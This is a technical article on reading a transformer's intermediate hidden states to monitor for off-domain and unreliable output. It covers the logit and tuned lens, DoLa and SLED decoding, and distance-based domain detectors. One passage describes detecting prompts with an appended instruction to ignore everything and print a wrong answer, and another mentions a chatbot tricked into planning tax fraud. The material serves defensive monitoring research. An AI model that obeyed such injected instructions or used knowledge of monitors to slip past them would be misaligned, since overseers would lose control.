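# Monitoring a transformer's intermediate blocks for off-domain and unreliable output

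## What a transformer computes before it emits a token

A transformer is a neural network that predicts text from a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Almost all large language models are transformers. To choose each token of an answer, the model runs the text so far through a stack of similar units called blocks or layers. Each block revises a list of numbers for every token, and a token's list after a given block is called its hidden state. Users see only the resulting token, but whoever runs the model can copy the hidden states while it works.

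Monitoring here means turning those internal numbers into a warning about the answer. One reason to want a warning is that companies often use a general model for a narrow job, and the model can still answer requests outside that job. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give the example of a health-advice chatbot that a user tricks into planning tax fraud. They also mention a meal planner that returned toxic recipes when users typed in toxic ingredients. The other reason is that a model can stay on its subject and still be wrong. A monitor might catch either fault, but whether that leaves users better off depends on what the system does after the alarm.

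### One token through a decoder

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers, which read from left to right and predict the next token. Suppose a bank's assistant has written "To freeze a lost card, open the", and the next token will be "app". We trace the computation for the token "the", at position $t$. The formulas use the layout for modern decoders given in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

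The model first looks up a learned vector of $d$ numbers for the token $x_t$. This is the embedding:

$$h_t^{(0)} = W_E[x_t]$$

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, adds a second learned vector for the position. Many newer models bring position in later, inside attention.

Block $\ell$ starts from $h_t^{(\ell-1)}$ and rescales it, so that large and small vectors enter the block at a common size:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}} \odot \gamma$$

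Here $\gamma$ is a learned list of scales and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Writing $\bar h$ for the rescaled vector, each attention head (a block has several, working in parallel) then computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token up to it:

$$q_t = R_t W_Q \bar h_t, \qquad k_j = R_j W_K \bar h_j, \qquad v_j = W_V \bar h_j$$

The matrix $R$ rotates a vector by an amount that depends on its position, which is how word order gets in. The head compares the query with each key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

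$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad j \le t$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. At "the", one head might put most of its weight on "card" and another on "open". The attention update is the weighted sum of the values, mapped back to $d$ numbers and added up over heads:

$$a_t^{(\ell)} = \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj} v_j, \qquad h_t^{(\ell-\frac12)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)}$$

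The original transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), instead joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that both methods give the same sum, so a monitor can read each head's contribution separately. The half-step label marks the state between the two parts of the block, and is also used in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024).

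The feed-forward part comes second. It works on each position alone, so nothing passes between tokens here:

$$m_t^{(\ell)} = W_2\,\phi\big(W_1 \mathrm{Norm}(h_t^{(\ell-\frac12)})\big), \qquad h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-\frac12)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

The function $\phi$ sets negative numbers to zero, or nearly so. After $L$ blocks the hidden state is the embedding plus everything that the blocks have added:

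$$h_t^{(L)} = h_t^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. They point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. A single entry of a hidden state therefore need not mean anything by itself, and a monitor does better to look for directions across the whole vector. The stream is also crowded: halfway up a 50-block model, the feed-forward parts below have about 100 times as many units as the stream has entries. (The 2017 design normalises after each addition, so in models of that kind the plain sum above does not hold.)

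To get from the last hidden state to a token, the model normalises once more and multiplies by an output matrix. That gives the logits, one score for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$z_t = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_t^{(L)}), \qquad p(v) = \frac{\exp z_t[v]}{\sum_u \exp z_t[u]}$$

Qasim and colleagues leave the final normalisation out of their output formula, but *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) includes it in its pseudocode for GPT-2. The normalisation is easy to overlook, but it matters for the logit lens, a technique that applies the output step to an earlier block's state. After the output step, the system either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

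A monitor can read at any of these places:

| Where | What is there | Numbers for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $h_t^{(0)}$ | $d$ |
| Attention, before mixing | queries, keys and values | a few vectors per block, shorter than $d$ in each head |
| Attention weights | $\alpha_{tj}$ | one per visible token, per head, per block |
| Attention update | $a_t^{(\ell)}$, whole or by head | $d$ per block, or $d$ per head |
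| Between the two parts | $h_t^{(\ell-\frac12)}$ | $d$ per block |
| Inside the feed-forward part | output of $\phi$ | typically $4d$ per block |
| Feed-forward update | $m_t^{(\ell)}$ | $d$ per block |
| End of the block | $h_t^{(\ell)}$ | $d$ per block |
| After the last normalisation | $\mathrm{Norm}(h_t^{(L)})$ | $d$ |
| Output | logits $z_t$, probabilities $p$ | one per vocabulary token |

The version of Google's Gemma 3 that Qasim and colleagues use has 34 blocks and $d = 2{,}560$, so its end-of-block states alone contain 87,040 numbers per token.

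Much of what a transformer computes before it emits a token is redundant. Qasim and colleagues prove that the hidden states of all positions at any single block completely determine the next-token probabilities, since later blocks use nothing else. A monitor that reads one block at every position therefore has, in principle, all the information available to the rest of the computation, but one that reads only the newest position does not, because later blocks also use the hidden states at earlier positions. Even when the information is present, a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) may miss what the next thirty blocks extract.

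### Encoders and cross-attention

The condition $j \le t$ in the attention formula is the causal mask. An encoder drops it, so every token attends to the whole text, and the hidden state of "the" depends on "app" as well as on "open". BERT, an encoder-only model, learns by filling in tokens hidden during training. The rest of the arithmetic is much the same, but a monitor built on an encoder has to wait until the text is complete or reprocess it each time it grows.

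The original transformer has both parts. Its encoder reads the source, for instance a sentence to translate, and its decoder writes the output one token at a time. Between self-attention and the feed-forward part, each decoder block has a third step, cross-attention. The formula is the one above, except that the queries come from the decoder's current state and the keys and values come from the encoder's final states:

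$$q_t = W_Q h_t^{\text{dec}}, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j^{\text{enc}}, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j^{\text{enc}}$$

Cross-attention has no causal mask, because the source is already complete. With cross-attention, a monitor can also read the encoder's states, the weights that link each output token to the source tokens, and the update those weights produce. A decoder-only model summarising a document uses ordinary self-attention instead, with the document and answer in one sequence.

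### Why prefill and decode give the same hidden states

A decoder handles text in two phases. In prefill, it reads the input, such as the user's question, in one parallel pass. In decode, it generates tokens one at a time, feeding each one back in to get the next. It stores every token's keys and values in the KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. *PrefillShare* (2026) writes both phases as one function that takes an empty cache in prefill and a filled one in decode.

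Prefill and decode compute the same hidden states because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The embedding of token $t$ depends only on that token and its position. If every state at block $\ell-1$ depends only on its own token and earlier ones, then so does every state at block $\ell$. By induction, no hidden state depends on later tokens, which are present during prefill but not yet generated during decode. A developer can therefore train a monitor on saved transcripts, with one prefill pass for each, and then run it live.

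All the readings for "the" are available before the model emits "app", so a monitor has time to intervene. But "app" gets its own hidden state only when the model processes it at the next step, so the last token of an answer may never get one unless the system makes an extra pass.

On real hardware, results with and without the cache agree only approximately. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (Zhang, 2026) compares continuing from a stored cache with a fresh prefill on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. All 24 tokens matched, and the logits differed by at most 0.02. Qasim and colleagues likewise got identical 30-token outputs with and without the cache on six models. But *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) reports that on school maths problems, three models using 16-bit arithmetic produced different text with and without the cache in every case, even under greedy decoding. The differences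 in tokens disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic.

The results probably conflict partly because the tests count different things. Chodavarapu and Xu generated up to 128 tokens and counted a single differing token as a divergence. Rounding changes a token only where two candidates are nearly tied, and a longer answer has more of these near-ties. The proof by Qasim and colleagues also assumes that both routes add numbers in the same order. Servers don't guarantee this. *Vosti* (2026) describes how the order of addition on graphics processors depends on the shape of the input, which changes as other users' requests join and leave the batch. These differences don't fully explain a rate of 100%.

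Rounding is less of a problem for a monitor that rereads a saved answer, because the tokens are already fixed. It still affects the hidden states, but this should matter mainly for scores close to the alarm threshold. Compressing the cache is riskier. When Zhang stored it as 8-bit integers, only 16 of 32 tokens matched.

Some newer designs deliberately allow prefill and decode to compute different states for the same token. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes a system that stops early on some tokens during decode but always runs prefill at full depth, so a token may get different keys and values when it is reread. *ParaTTT* (2026) measures a mismatch in a model whose prefill approximates the step-by-step calculation that decode performs exactly. For such models, a developer should train the monitor on states saved during decode.

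### Two kinds of fault

Off-domain output is text outside the subject, task or language that a deployment covers, whether or not it is true. Unreliable output is text on any subject that is likely to be false, unsupported by its source or wrongly reasoned. It includes hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the given source.

*OffTopicEval* (2025), a benchmark for assistants with a narrow job, includes instructions for a "BankHelper". It may help with balance inquiries, card activation and general banking questions, and it may not give financial, tax or legal advice. Suppose that the bank's help page tells customers to activate new cards in the app. Four answers are then possible:

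| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On-domain | "Activate your new card in the app before you use it." | "Your new card is already active when it arrives." |
| Off-domain | "Holding many different shares lowers the risk from any one company." | "Shares that you hold for five years cannot lose money." |

Both answers in the bottom row are about money, and a person might well ask a bank about shares. They are off-domain because this deployer ruled out financial advice. Another bank could allow it, which would move the same answers to a different row without changing whether they are true.

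Neither label determines the other, but the two may be correlated in practice if a model makes more mistakes outside its usual subject. That correlation can make a test misleading. If every off-domain answer in a test set is false, a detector of falsehood and a detector of off-domain text can get the same score, and nobody can tell from the score which one they have built.

A label such as off-domain applies to a span of text (a sentence, a claim or a full answer) rather than to a single token. The token "the" occurs in both "open the app" and "sell the shares", and it belongs to neither subject. Emde and colleagues accordingly define a domain as a set of whole token sequences. From the first attention update onwards, however, the hidden state at "the" carries information about the words before it, so a monitor can use that state as evidence about the span.

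When such evidence is combined across tokens, the total depends on the answer's length. Emde and colleagues compare the probability that a general model gives to an answer with the probability from a small model trained only on in-domain text. In their made-up example, the ratio is 2 per token for on-domain text and 10 per token for off-domain text. Ten on-domain tokens then have a total ratio of 1,024, while three off-domain tokens have a total of 1,000, so a single cut-off on the total would flag the on-domain answer first. Dividing the logarithm of the total ratio by the number of tokens gives the off-domain answer the higher score.

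### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each answer a score, and the system flags answers that score at or above some threshold. With faulty answers as the cases to catch, there are four counts: true positives (TP, faulty and flagged), false negatives (FN, faulty and missed), false positives (FP, sound but flagged) and true negatives (TN, sound and passed). The usual measures are ratios of these:

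- Recall, the share of faulty answers that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- False positive rate, the share of sound answers that it flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision, the share of flagged answers that really are faulty: TP / (TP + FP).

All three change with the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

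If two faulty answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound ones have scores of 0.6 and 0.1, there are four pairs of one faulty and one sound answer. The 0.9 is higher than both sound scores, and the 0.4 is higher only than the 0.1. The faulty answer therefore has the higher score in three of the four pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

The name comes from a graph of recall against false positive rate as the threshold falls. Here recall is 0.5 while the false positive rate goes from 0 to 0.5, and 1 after that, so the area under the graph is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, as before. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the items scored 0.9 and 0.6, and precision, recall and false positive rate are all 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raises recall to 1 and precision to two thirds, while the false positive rate stays at 0.5.

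Precision also depends on how common faults are. If a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% is run on 10,000 answers, 2,000 of them faulty, it flags 1,600 faulty answers and 400 sound ones, so its precision is 80%. If only 100 are faulty, it flags 80 of them and 495 sound ones, and precision falls to about 14%. The detector's AUROC could be identical in both cases, so a high AUROC on a test set where half the answers are faulty is a poor guide to how many alarms will be false in a deployment where faults are rare.

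## Reading intermediate layers as token predictions

A detector needs a score, and a raw hidden state doesn't supply one. The quickest way to make it readable is to turn it into a guess at the next token, because the model already has the parts for that: the final normalisation and the output matrix $W_U$. They normally run once, after the last block, but they accept any vector of the right length. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, ran them on the intermediate states of GPT-2 and named the technique the logit lens:

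$$z_t^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_t^{(\ell)}), \qquad q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t^{(\ell)}\big)$$

At the last block, $q_L$ is the model's real output. At an earlier block, the lens shows what the output would be if every remaining block added nothing to the residual stream.

Take the bank's assistant again, at "To freeze a lost card, open the", and shrink the model to three blocks, hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of four words. Let the scales $\gamma$ all be 1, and let the rows of $W_U$ be (0, 2) for "app", (2, 0) for "door", (1, 1) for "account" and (−1, −1) for "card". Suppose that the state after block 1 is (7, 1). Its root mean square is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$, so the normalised state is (1.4, 0.2) and the four logits are 0.4, 2.8, 1.6 and −1.6. Softmax then puts 71% on "door". If block 2 adds (0, 16) and block 3 adds (0, 32), the same steps give:

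| After | State | app | door | account | card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | (7, 1) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Block 2 | (7, 17) | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Block 3 (the output) | (7, 49) | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Real readings can look much like this. On a 48-block GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that readings from the earliest blocks were often nonsense, later ones were words of roughly the right kind, and those from the middle of the network were often already close to the final distribution. For example, an intermediate reading after "model with 175" was "million".

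The architecture doesn't guarantee that this works. *interpreting GPT* points out that a model could rotate its hidden states differently in every block and still compute the same output, in which case the lens would show gibberish. According to the post, GPT-2 doesn't do this because each block only adds to the stream, and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are tendencies, and some models depart from them.

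### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give several cases where the plain lens breaks down. With BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token, which is rarely a plausible continuation. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, they fed in part of the abstract of *Attention Is All You Need* and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. (Their discussion suggests that this was a more forgiving version of the lens, which also runs the model's last block. nostalgebraist had added that version because the plain one extracted nothing useful from the GPT-Neo family.)

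In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some words over others, whatever the text was. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a large body of text and found that the averages in those layers differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

They trace these failures to two causes. The later blocks' updates don't average out to zero, so leaving them out shifts the state. And the directions that carry information drift from layer to layer, partly because a few entries of the hidden state grow very large at some depths. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

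$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the reading $q_\ell$ as close as possible to the final distribution $p$, on average over ordinary text:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

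The lens is trained to predict the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. Training therefore requires no true-or-false labels, but it also gives the lens no information about the output's correctness.

Training takes 250 steps, and a full set of layers takes under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. The tuned lens had much lower bias than the plain one and predicted text better across the models tested. It also kept working after the model was trained further. A lens fitted to LLaMA-13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from LLaMA-13B, with a loss of at most 0.3 bits per byte. This could save a good deal of refitting for an operator who often updates a deployed model.

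### Decoding attention and feed-forward parts separately

The final state is a sum, so the logits can be split in the same way. Let $s_t$ be the root mean square of the final state. If we hold it fixed, every update makes its own contribution to every token's score:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{s_t}\Big[W_U(\gamma \odot h_t^{(0)}) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_U(\gamma \odot a_t^{(\ell)}) + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W_U(\gamma \odot m_t^{(\ell)})\Big]$$

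In the toy model, block 3 added (0, 32). Suppose that its attention part added (0, 40) and its feed-forward part added (0, −8). The final state (7, 49) has a root mean square of 35, so attention added 80/35, or about 2.29, to the logit of "app", and the feed-forward part subtracted about 0.46. A reading at the end of the block would show only the net gain of 1.83, not the two opposing contributions. In a 2021 notebook, nostalgebraist explored such contributions in models of up to 2.7 billion parameters.

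The scale $s_t$ must be computed from the whole state. Normalising each update separately would turn (0, 40) into (0, 1.41) and (0, −8) into (0, −1.41), erasing a fivefold difference in size. The split also counts only direct effects. An attention update in block 2 may matter mostly because it changes what block 3 computes, but the formula attributes that effect to block 3.

### What changes with depth

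A set of readings from every layer gives a monitor several things to measure. One is the depth at which the top token settles. Belrose and colleagues call this the prediction depth, the layer after which the top token no longer changes; in the toy model it is block 2. A second is the rank of the eventual winner, which for "app" goes from third to first and stays there. Rank can show progress that the top token hides, since the final choice may sit in second or third place for many layers. A third is the distance between a layer's distribution and the final one. In the toy model, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)$ is 2.2 bits after block 1 and 0.05 bits after block 2. KL is asymmetric, so some methods use the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares both distributions with their average:

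$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p + q)$$

Late settling and strong disagreement seem to be closer to signs of a difficult question than of a wrong answer. Belrose and colleagues used 143 saved checkpoints of Pythia-12B to record when in training its answer to each test question became fixed. Questions learned later also had a greater prediction depth on all 11 tasks they report, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. With the plain lens, two of the 11 correlations were negative, so the result depends on the choice of lens.

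How much the layers disagree also depends on the kind of word. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) read token predictions from LLaMA-7B's intermediate layers as it answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The JSD between these predictions and the final layer's stayed very high into the upper layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986". It was small from the middle layers onward for words such as "was" and "the" and for words copied from the question. The name and date were both correct, but a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the layers disagreed would have flagged them.

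Token predictions from intermediate layers have been better at detecting unusual inputs. Belrose and colleagues gave Pythia-12B multiple-choice prompts with an appended instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. They used the tuned lens to record the log probability of each option at each layer, and fitted a standard outlier detector to normal prompts only. The detector identified the altered prompts with an AUROC of 1.00 on five of nine tasks, compared with 0.61 to 1.00 on the same five using the logit lens. With the tuned lens, it scored only 0.73 on ARC-Easy and 0.64 on SciQ.

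These numbers are less impressive than they look. A simpler detector, which measured how far one middle-layer hidden state was from the normal ones, also scored 1.00 on all five easy tasks and clearly beat the tuned lens on two others. The attacked prompts also shared the same instruction, with only the wrong answer changed. A search for that sentence would have found them, but the comparison includes no text-only detector.

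### A decodable token may not be one the model uses

When the lens shows "door" after block 1, it means that the state at that depth, passed through the output step, favours "door". It does not show whether later blocks use this, or that the model was going to output "door" until a later block changed the prediction. In BLOOM, for example, the lens shows the input token layer after layer, even though that token is not a candidate for the output.

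The lens can also miss information that the model has. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice, and looked at the lens's predictions just before the second "plasma". The model's final prediction was correct, but "plasma" ranked low in the lens's predictions until the last few layers. The model must have kept the information in a form that the lens couldn't decode.

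A tuned lens raises another concern because it has its own learned parameters. If text about lost cards is usually followed by "app" in the training data, $A_\ell$ can learn to predict "app" directly from the topic, even if the model's later blocks compute that prediction differently.

Finding out what a model uses requires changing the hidden state and observing the output. Belrose and colleagues did this for Pythia-410M. They searched for the directions in a layer's hidden state that most influenced the tuned lens, replaced the state's component along each direction with its average value, and ran the rest of the model. Directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model's output more, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18. They saw no direction at that layer that affected the lens strongly but the model weakly. However, even the directions that least affected the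 lens had some effect on the output.

That is decent evidence that the tuned lens uses features the model relies on. But it is an average over many tokens, so it doesn't guarantee this for any single reading. This is acceptable for a monitor that only has to produce a useful score, but it matters much more if someone plans to change the output based on what an early layer shows.

### Choosing tokens by contrasting layers

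DoLa makes exactly that kind of change. Chuang and colleagues start from the idea that later layers add factual knowledge. Their example is the capital of Washington State: "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, while "Olympia", the right answer, gains probability as the text passes through the higher layers. So they score each token by how much it has gained since some earlier layer $M$:

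$$F(v) = \log\frac{q_L(v)}{q_M(v)} \quad \text{if } q_L(v) \ge c\,\max_w q_L(w), \qquad F(v) = -\infty \text{ otherwise}$$

A softmax over $F$ gives the new probabilities. The cut-off $c$, set to 0.1, excludes tokens to which the final layer gives very low probability. At each step, the method sets $M$ to the candidate layer with the largest JSD from the final layer. The developer uses validation data to choose the range of candidate layers, such as the upper half.

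Suppose that token A has a probability of 0.45 at the early layer and 0.50 at the end, while token B goes from 0.10 to 0.40. Ordinary greedy decoding picks A. The contrast gives

$$F(A) = \log\frac{0.50}{0.45} \approx 0.11, \qquad F(B) = \log\frac{0.40}{0.10} \approx 1.39$$

so B wins, and after the softmax it has 78% if no other token passes the cut-off. Now add a token C that rises from 0.005 to 0.06. It clears the cut-off of 0.05, its ratio is 12, and it beats both A and B even though the model gives it a final probability of only 6%.

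The formula favours tokens that gain probability in the late layers, whether or not they are correct. This helps when the late layers supply a fact, as with Olympia, and does harm when they introduce a mistake. Belrose and colleagues reproduced a case of such late mistakes, first reported by Halawi and colleagues. They gave three models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. Contrasting the last layer with an early one would, if anything, push these models further towards the wrong answers.

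The formula also has no term for a domain. Both distributions come from one model reading one text, and neither depends on what the bank allows its assistant to discuss. If a customer gets the assistant to advise on shares, DoLa may make the advice more accurate, but the advice will still be outside the assistant's job. Emde and colleagues use a similar-looking ratio, but one of its two distributions comes from an in-domain model.

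SLED, from Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, uses every early layer and keeps more of the original output. For each early layer $n$, it takes the difference between that layer's logits and the final ones. It then compares this difference with the direction in which training would have moved the logits if token $i$ had been the right answer:

$$m_i^{(n)} = \Big[\max\big(\cos(z^{(n)} - z^{(L)},\ q_n - e_i),\ 0\big)\Big]^2$$

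where $e_i$ is 1 for token $i$ and 0 for every other token. The method adds these scores up over layers and rescales them so that they sum to 1, which gives an estimate $m_i$ of where the truth lies. Finally it moves the output logits part of the way towards the estimate, with a rate $r$ (at a sampling temperature of 1):

$$\tilde z_i = z_i^{(L)} - r\,\big(p_i - m_i\big)$$

We can apply SLED to A and B, using one early layer, only those two tokens, and log probabilities as the logits. The cosine is negative for A and 0.86 for B, so the estimate puts all its weight on B. The new logits are $\log 0.50 - 0.5r$ for A and $\log 0.40 + 0.6r$ for B, and B overtakes A once the rate $r$ exceeds about 0.2. SLED therefore also favors tokens whose probability rises in the late layers, but a small rate does not change the top token when the output is confident.

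SLED averages the estimates it derives from the differences between layers, and here these favour B. *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), Google's summary of the method, describes SLED as taking a weighted average of the distributions from all the layers. This is easy to misread as a plain average of those distributions, which would favour A here, with 0.475 against 0.25.

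### Later tests of DoLa and SLED

In the first results for DoLa, Chuang and colleagues reported that it raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 score on TruthfulQA from 40.6 to 63.8. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and MC2 is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers among those offered. When the model wrote its own answers, the share that were both true and informative rose from 26.9% to 40.8%. The researchers also found that contrasting layers did not improve the factual accuracy of a small GPT-2.

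Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried DoLa on ten models and found an error in the original scoring. The original code had skipped the softmax and added up raw values of $F$ over the tokens of an answer, which can favour or penalise an answer for its length. With the softmax restored, MC2 for LLaMA-7B rose to 52 instead of 64. Of the nine other models, only Pythia-6.9B gained much, from 37 to 52. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, ran DoLa again as a baseline and got good results from it. Set side by side, the MC2 scores are hard to reconcile:

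| Model | Tested by | Plain decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Chuang and colleagues | 40.6 | 63.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | Da Silva and colleagues | 41 | 52 |
| LLaMA-7B | Sakai and colleagues | 40.4 | 56.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Da Silva and colleagues | 48 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | Sakai and colleagues | 48.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemma-7B | Zhang and colleagues | 47.6 | 43.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Sakai and colleagues | 47.5 | 57.7 |
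| Llama 3 8B | Da Silva and colleagues | 49 | 49 |
| Llama 3 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| Qwen 2 72B | Da Silva and colleagues | 63 | 46 |

Two teams tested DoLa on Gemma-7B from almost the same baseline and found opposite effects. The most likely reason is that they chose different candidate layers. Zhang and colleagues let DoLa choose among all early layers, although they observe that it does worse with a larger set. Sakai and colleagues used validation to pick one half of the network and excluded the embedding. Zhang and colleagues' choice of layers makes their comparison between SLED and DoLa rather unfair to DoLa.

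The gap on Mistral-7B is harder to explain. Sakai and colleagues follow the original scoring protocol, so the missing softmax may account for some of it. But they also report a gain on MC1, which only checks whether the model's top choice is correct, and restoring the softmax did not change LLaMA-7B's MC1 score. Overall, the null results from Da Silva and colleagues seem more informative. They tried several layer ranges and cut-offs and reported the setting with the best MC1 score for each model, which should have favored DoLa.

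They also offer a reason for the failure. On TruthfulQA, the probabilities of right and wrong answers both stay low through the early layers and begin to climb at the same layer, so a contrast with an early layer can't tell them apart. *PruneCD* (2025) reports that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa often selected the earliest layer available, and its early distributions had an average entropy of 11.75, against 1.37 for the full model. A uniform distribution over that model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens has an entropy of 11.76 in natural-log units, so if the paper uses the same units, the early distributions are nearly uniform. Dividing by a uniform distribution changes no token's rank, so DoLa would mostly reproduce ordinary decoding, which fits the flat result for Llama 3 8B.

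The evidence for SLED is more favourable, but most of it comes from its developers. On FACTOR, where a model must pick the true continuation of a passage from four options, Zhang and colleagues report that SLED raised Gemma-7B's score from 60.4% to 65.6%. On school maths problems, the LLaMA 2 models gained less than one percentage point. Reading all the layers also takes time. On the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, SLED took about 138 milliseconds per token, against 83 for plain decoding. In their 2025 post, Rashtchian and Juan extend the results to Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS and claim improvements of up to 16%.

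*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025), a related method, fits a linear regression to the logits across layers and uses it to adjust the output. It reports gains of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA and 7.3% on school maths, but it is uncertain whether such gains carry over to other models. To use SLED as a baseline on newer models, *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) had to rework the code, with advice from SLED's original developers, and search again for good settings on each model. An operator would probably have to do the same after every change of model, even though SLED needs no training.

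## Detecting that a request or response has left its domain

A detector of off-domain text needs a separate description of the domain, usually a set of example requests or a written instruction, because comparing a model's layers cannot determine which topics a bank, for example, allows its assistant to discuss. The developer also has to choose whether the detector labels the user's prompt, the whole response, or each token of the response.

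### Prompt, response or token

Labelling the prompt gives the earliest warning. If a customer asks which shares to buy, the system can reject the request before it generates anything. But the label describes only the request, so a prompt detector would miss an answer that drifts into tax law after a question about a card fee. It would also raise an alarm when the model properly declines an off-domain request.

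A response label deals with both cases, but only once the text is complete. If the system displays tokens as they arrive, the user may have read the text by then. A single label for a long answer also doesn't show where the answer left the domain.

Token labels can show that a response has left its domain while the model is still writing it. But they are expensive to produce, and *NExT-Guard*, a 2026 paper on catching unsafe output as it is generated, argues that detectors trained on them overfit severely. Each label actually gives the topic of the passage around the token.

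### Distance from in-domain examples

One way to describe a domain is to collect prompts that belong to it, save a hidden state for each (say, the one at the last token), and measure how far a new prompt's state lies from them. Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, but hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu)}$$

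Here $\mu$ is the mean of the in-domain states, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. When the entries are uncorrelated, the formula divides each entry's difference from the mean by that entry's standard deviation, then takes the ordinary length of the resulting vector.

Suppose that the states have two uncorrelated entries with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. Then

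$$d(2,0) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2^2}{4}} = 1, \qquad d(0,2) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2^2}{0.25}} = 4$$

The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean, but the first is one standard deviation out and the second is four. If the in-domain states follow a normal distribution, about 61% of them lie further out than (2, 0), measured in standard deviations, and about 0.03% lie further out than (0, 2).

$\Sigma$ is hard to estimate for real models. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers has a covariance matrix with about 3.3 million distinct entries, and the estimated matrix has no inverse unless there are more examples than dimensions. Developers therefore simplify the matrix or reduce the number of dimensions first. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) cites earlier work that applied this detection method to encoders such as BERT. The simple detector that matched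 the tuned lens on Belrose and colleagues' five easiest tasks is a related method.

A single mean can also describe a domain badly. If a bank's in-domain requests form two clusters, around (−5, 0) and (5, 0), their mean is (0, 0). A request at that point has a distance of zero even though it resembles no in-domain request.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this problem by comparing a new prompt with individual examples. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) uses a labelled bank of 50 allowed and 50 disallowed prompts. The model's weights stay frozen, and changing the domain means changing the bank.

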